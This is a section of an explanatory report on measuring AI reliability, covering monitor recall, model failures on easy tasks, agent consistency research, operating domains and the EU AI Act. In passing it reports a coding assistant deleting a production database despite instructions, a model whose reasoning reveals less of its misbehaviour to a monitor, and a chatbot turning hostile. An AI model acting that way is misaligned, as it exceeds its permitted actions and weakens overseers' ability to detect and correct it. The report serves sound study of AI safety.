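Measuring what a detector misses in live use takes a lot of work. In the example above, the detector passed nearly a million messages as harmless, and 10 of them were bad. A reviewer who read the passed messages at random would have to read about 100,000 to find a bad one.

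Recall can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's monitor judged the coding tasks by the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than Sol, but part of that drop could come from weaker detection, since halving recall would by itself account for nearly all of it. A real improvement is still likely, because Astra also did better on other tests. In simulated office work without extra instructions about when to ask for approval, 3.4% of Astra's runs had an unwanted outcome, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

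Reports from outsiders provide a partial check on the failure rates that companies publish. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents with its models. A company can compare such reports with its monitoring records. If outsiders find ten incidents in traffic that the company also monitored, and the monitor flagged six of them, the monitor's recall is roughly 60%, and the company should revise its published rate upwards.

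## Failures on easy tasks and the operating domain of a general-purpose model

Language models make mistakes on tasks that most people find easy as well as on difficult or unusual ones, which makes it harder to decide where they can be used safely. If a model failed mainly on difficult or unusual requests, a company could make it safer by keeping those requests away from it, much as a taxi company keeps its vehicles off icy roads. An overall failure rate does not show whether a model's failures follow this pattern.

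### Human ratings of difficulty

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families. Ten were GPT models from OpenAI (up to GPT-4), ten were LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve were BLOOM models from the research project BigScience. All are now several generations old. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and rearranged information, for example by putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. Each type of task came in 15 wordings.

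The researchers rated every question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people they expected to get it wrong. They based the scale on a survey of ordinary people. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling "efe" scored 18.

The models failed more often on questions that people found harder, so a user's sense of difficulty was some guide to when a model would be right. But the models made mistakes in almost every range of easy questions. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

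Newer models in the study also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead. Human checkers frequently accepted wrong answers. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check, were the only tasks where the models and checkers together let few errors through.

Zhou and colleagues did not know how often people send each kind of question, so their results can't show whether most failures in real use come from easy questions, though they may well. Suppose 95% of a model's requests are easy and it fails on 1% of them, while the other 5% are hard and it fails on 15%. In 10,000 requests, the easy ones cause 95 failures and the hard ones 75. The easy requests cause more failures because they are much more common, which is also why the turn across a busy road caused most of the invented taxi's failures.

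### Simple tasks and newer models

The 2024 study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. In a separate document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar mistakes by four later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. They picked these examples by hand, so the document shows the mistakes happened but not how often.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, systematically tested reasoning models, including on tasks that were tedious rather than difficult, such as counting several words in a long passage. OpenAI's o1 did this almost perfectly in short passages but scored below 40% in much longer ones. A small chance of error at each step can add up to such a drop. At 1% per step, a model has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps.

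They also took 97 well-known puzzles and changed them to make them trivial. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour. The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each can meet a yellow one, and then all are maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions, often because they reused the reasoning for the original. The models did better when the easy version had a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams. Gaps in the training data don't easily explain these failures, because the models had apparently seen too much of a very similar problem.

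By 2026, at least one model had an error-free range on a simple task. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, defines a model's "zero-error horizon" as the largest problem size up to which it solves every problem correctly. With *T<sub>n</sub>* as the set of all problems up to size *n*, and *C* as the set the model answers correctly, the definition is

$$\text{ZEH} = \max\{n \mid T_n \subseteq C\}$$

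GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 15,876 multiplications of two numbers from 1 to 126. Its first error was on 127 × 82, where it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414. It failed much earlier when deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of ones. It was right about every string of up to four digits but wrong about 11000.

Average accuracy can hide differences in where models first fail. Two models from the Qwen2.5 family both got 98.6% of multiplications up to 99 × 99 right, but one made its first error at 34 and the other at 43.

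Sato tested every problem below the horizon, so the result does not depend on a sample. However, it holds only for one wording of the question, with greedy decoding. A smaller Qwen model had a horizon of 15 with one wording and made an error at 13 with another. Most of the tests gave GPT-5.2 no calculator and asked for only the answer. A calculator would prevent most multiplication errors if the model used it. Even the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons first often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced.

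Models are not good at judging which tasks are easy for them. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam with and without irrelevant details in the questions. The details lowered the share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points on average, and by about 21 points on problems a model solved at least half the time without them. Accuracy fell most on problems the model itself had rated as easy. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but their ratings were otherwise weak predictors of success. A company that limited a model to problems the model rated as easy would therefore not have found a safe range.

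Strong models fail almost completely at some tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) covers 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Newer models may do better, and few people ask a chatbot to count tangled loops. Failures this frequent are also easier to manage than occasional ones, because a company that tries the task a few times will notice that it can't give this work to the model.

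### Two agents with the same average

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as a browser or a database, to carry out a task in several steps. Suppose two agents handle travel bookings for a company, and each succeeds 90% of the time. One is consistent and fails on every trip with more than one airline, which make up a tenth of requests, and on nothing else. The other is erratic and has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each request.

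| | Consistent agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 requests | 100 | About 100 |
| Failures if staff take over the 100 multi-airline trips | 0 in 900 | About 90 in 900 |
| Requests that would succeed in all of five attempts | 90% | 59% |
| Requests that would succeed in at least one of five attempts | 90% | 99.999% |

The company can make the consistent agent safe by excluding multi-airline trips, but it would have to exclude every request to make the erratic agent safe.

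The company can exclude bad requests only if it can recognise them beforehand. That is easy if they all involve several airlines. If they have nothing visible in common, the company can exclude only the exact requests it has already tried, and it won't know which new ones to exclude.

The erratic agent needs a different remedy. If its failures are independent, running it five times and taking the majority result would cut its failure rate from 10% to about 0.9%, while the consistent agent would make the same mistake five times. But repetition is safe only if the agent can propose a booking without making it, because an agent that buys a ticket on each attempt would buy five.

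A Princeton University group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan measures this distinction in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They run each task several times, calculate the share of successful runs, double it, subtract 1 and square the result. They call the average over all tasks "outcome consistency". A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The consistent agent scores 1.0, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, if each task is run very many times. With the five runs per task that the researchers used, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average, because an unreliable task can succeed five times in a row by luck. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1.0, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

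### What the Princeton group found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of 165 tasks required the agents to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. Another had 26 airline customer-service tasks. It originally had 50, but earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Over these two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

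The tests used greedy decoding wherever the provider allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the results suggest. But the tests covered only one software set-up for each group of tasks, and only 26 customer-service tasks.

The medical study *Beyond accuracy* found extreme inconsistency between runs of the same model. Researchers tried twelve models as tools for automating assessments and ran each one three times. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on another run. Anyone who had run them only once might have ranked them among the best.

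The Princeton group measured robustness separately from consistency. They reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, then divided the accuracy on the reworded tasks by the original accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8. Scores varied considerably between models, although most models performed well despite technical faults such as a tool timing out. The sensitivity to wording fits the finding that rewording a harmful request can greatly change how likely a model is to answer it.

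*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) also tested how well models follow simple instructions when the wording changes. GPT-5 followed instructions about the number of words in 96.0% of cases, but its score fell to 88.0% when it had to succeed on all ten variants of each instruction. The smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

These drops are smaller than independent failures would produce. If GPT-5 had an independent 4% chance of failing on each variant, it would succeed on all ten only 66% of the time. Its failures therefore seem to cluster on particular instructions, so it resembles the consistent agent more than the erratic one. A developer could look for what those instructions have in common.

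### How severe the failures are

An agent that puts a file in the wrong folder and one that deletes it have both failed, but the first mistake takes seconds to correct. Rabanser and colleagues therefore count how often an agent breaks a rule and weight each violation by severity: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

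The researchers leave this score out of the overall reliability figure so that good results elsewhere can't hide a few disasters. But the score itself can hide them too. An agent with low-severity violations in 8% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 2%. If the severe violations are deleted customer records, few companies would consider the two equally safe. The researchers also publish frequency and severity separately, and those figures are more useful for deciding what an agent may do.

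In the customer-service tests, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Charges and refunds are an ordinary part of the job, and getting them wrong was the most common violation. High-severity violations were rare. However, another language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

### Proposals for an AI operating domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes extending the ODD from vehicles to AI systems in general. She argues that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model without knowing its use, because it has too many possible applications and each brings its own risks. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. A model used in several industries would need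 a separate risk assessment for each use.

Her ODD has five main categories:

- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, from users to those whose data the system processes
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability
- assets, such as data, money and computing equipment

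Assessors go through the categories and look for hazards that arise when the categories combine. In one example, a program that detects skin cancer was trained on too few images of darker skin and may miss cancers in patients who are not white.

Khlaaf's categories are mostly a checklist for assessors, unlike the ISO taxonomy of roads, weather and traffic. A hospital would want its cancer detector to work for patients of all races, rather than list the races for which it is allowed to work badly. If the detector didn't work for all of them, the hospital would have to stop using it until it did. Khlaaf also leaves others to determine how likely each hazard is, because no one had a satisfactory way to measure failure probabilities for such systems.

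### The objection from open-ended language

A more basic objection is that no one can list all the conditions in which people use language. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never considered, so it has neither a settled operational profile nor defined operating conditions. Even what counts as a failure is unclear, since an agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way.

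Driving is also open-ended, but an ODD is useful there because engineers can measure rain or speed and have good reason to expect more trouble as they increase. Researchers have not found measures that work nearly as well for language. The size of the numbers predicts errors fairly well in multiplication, and human difficulty ratings predict them less reliably in several other tasks, but slightly rewording a question may change the model's answer without changing where the question falls on any of these scales.

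Conversation length is one condition that software can measure exactly, so software can also enforce a limit on it. Early in 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could become hostile or declare its love during long exchanges. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, which in effect put a boundary on the chatbot's operating domain.

### Bounding a particular deployment

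The usual reply to the objection is that a company doesn't have to define an operating domain for every use of a model, only for its own. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which take on open-ended tasks with broadly useful tools, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. An airline's customer-service agent could have an ODD like this invented one, written in the same form as the taxi's:

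- Task: we allow changes, cancellations and refunds for the airline's own tickets. We do not allow medical, legal or visa advice.
- Users: we allow adult customers who have logged in and write in English. We do not allow travel agents who act for others.
- Tools: we allow the booking database and the refund system. We do not allow web browsing or running code.
- Permissions: we allow refunds of up to $500. Above that, a member of staff must approve the refund.
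- Length: we allow up to 30 messages. After that, a member of staff takes over.

Ordinary software can enforce most of the limits on tools, permissions and length. If the refund system rejects any payment above $500 without staff approval, neither the customer's wording nor the model's output can get around that limit. A written instruction to the model gives much weaker protection. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database despite instructions that forbade it, which it could not have done if its account had lacked delete permission. Tesla's owner's manual, also only a written instruction, failed to keep drivers off unsuitable roads.

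The limits on tasks are harder to enforce because something has to judge whether each message is within them. A customer who asks whether she can fly late in pregnancy may want the airline's policy, which is within the task, or medical advice, which is not. Another language model used to make that judgement can also be wrong.

A bounded deployment can also fail on tasks central to its domain. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after he had travelled. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. An airline's chatbot is meant to answer questions about fares, so excluding unusual topics would not have prevented the error. The airline could have had the chatbot quote the policy page or pass questions about refunds to staff.

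Limits on tools and permissions mainly reduce how much harm a mistake can do, and they work just as well for an erratic agent as for a consistent one. Suppose the airline's agent wrongly grants a refund on 1 request in 100. Over 10,000 requests under the $500 limit, it would still make about 100 mistakes, but they would cost the airline at most about $50,000. The airline would have to decide whether that many mistakes was acceptable.

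### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines two terms that serve some of the same purposes as an ODD. The "intended purpose" of a system is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documents and advertising. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

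An intended purpose resembles an ODD because the manufacturer decides both. But providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose.

Software that sorts job applications is in the high-risk class. Suppose its provider intends it to suggest a reading order and instructs recruiters to read every application. A busy recruiter may well reject everyone in the bottom half without reading their applications. That use is outside the intended purpose but easy to foresee, just as American regulators thought it foreseeable that drivers would stop watching the road with Autopilot on. The provider would have to plan for it, for example by showing the applications without scores. The provider would also struggle to argue that the use was unintended if it had advertised that the software would "cut your reading in half".

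A general-purpose model fits these terms less easily, because its developer may intend it for almost anything. The Act's separate rules for such models require developers to document the tasks they intend a model to perform and their policy on acceptable use. But a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider. A recruitment firm that turned a general chatbot into a tool for sorting applications would have to define that purpose and plan for the busy recruiter, even if the chatbot's developer had never thought about hiring.
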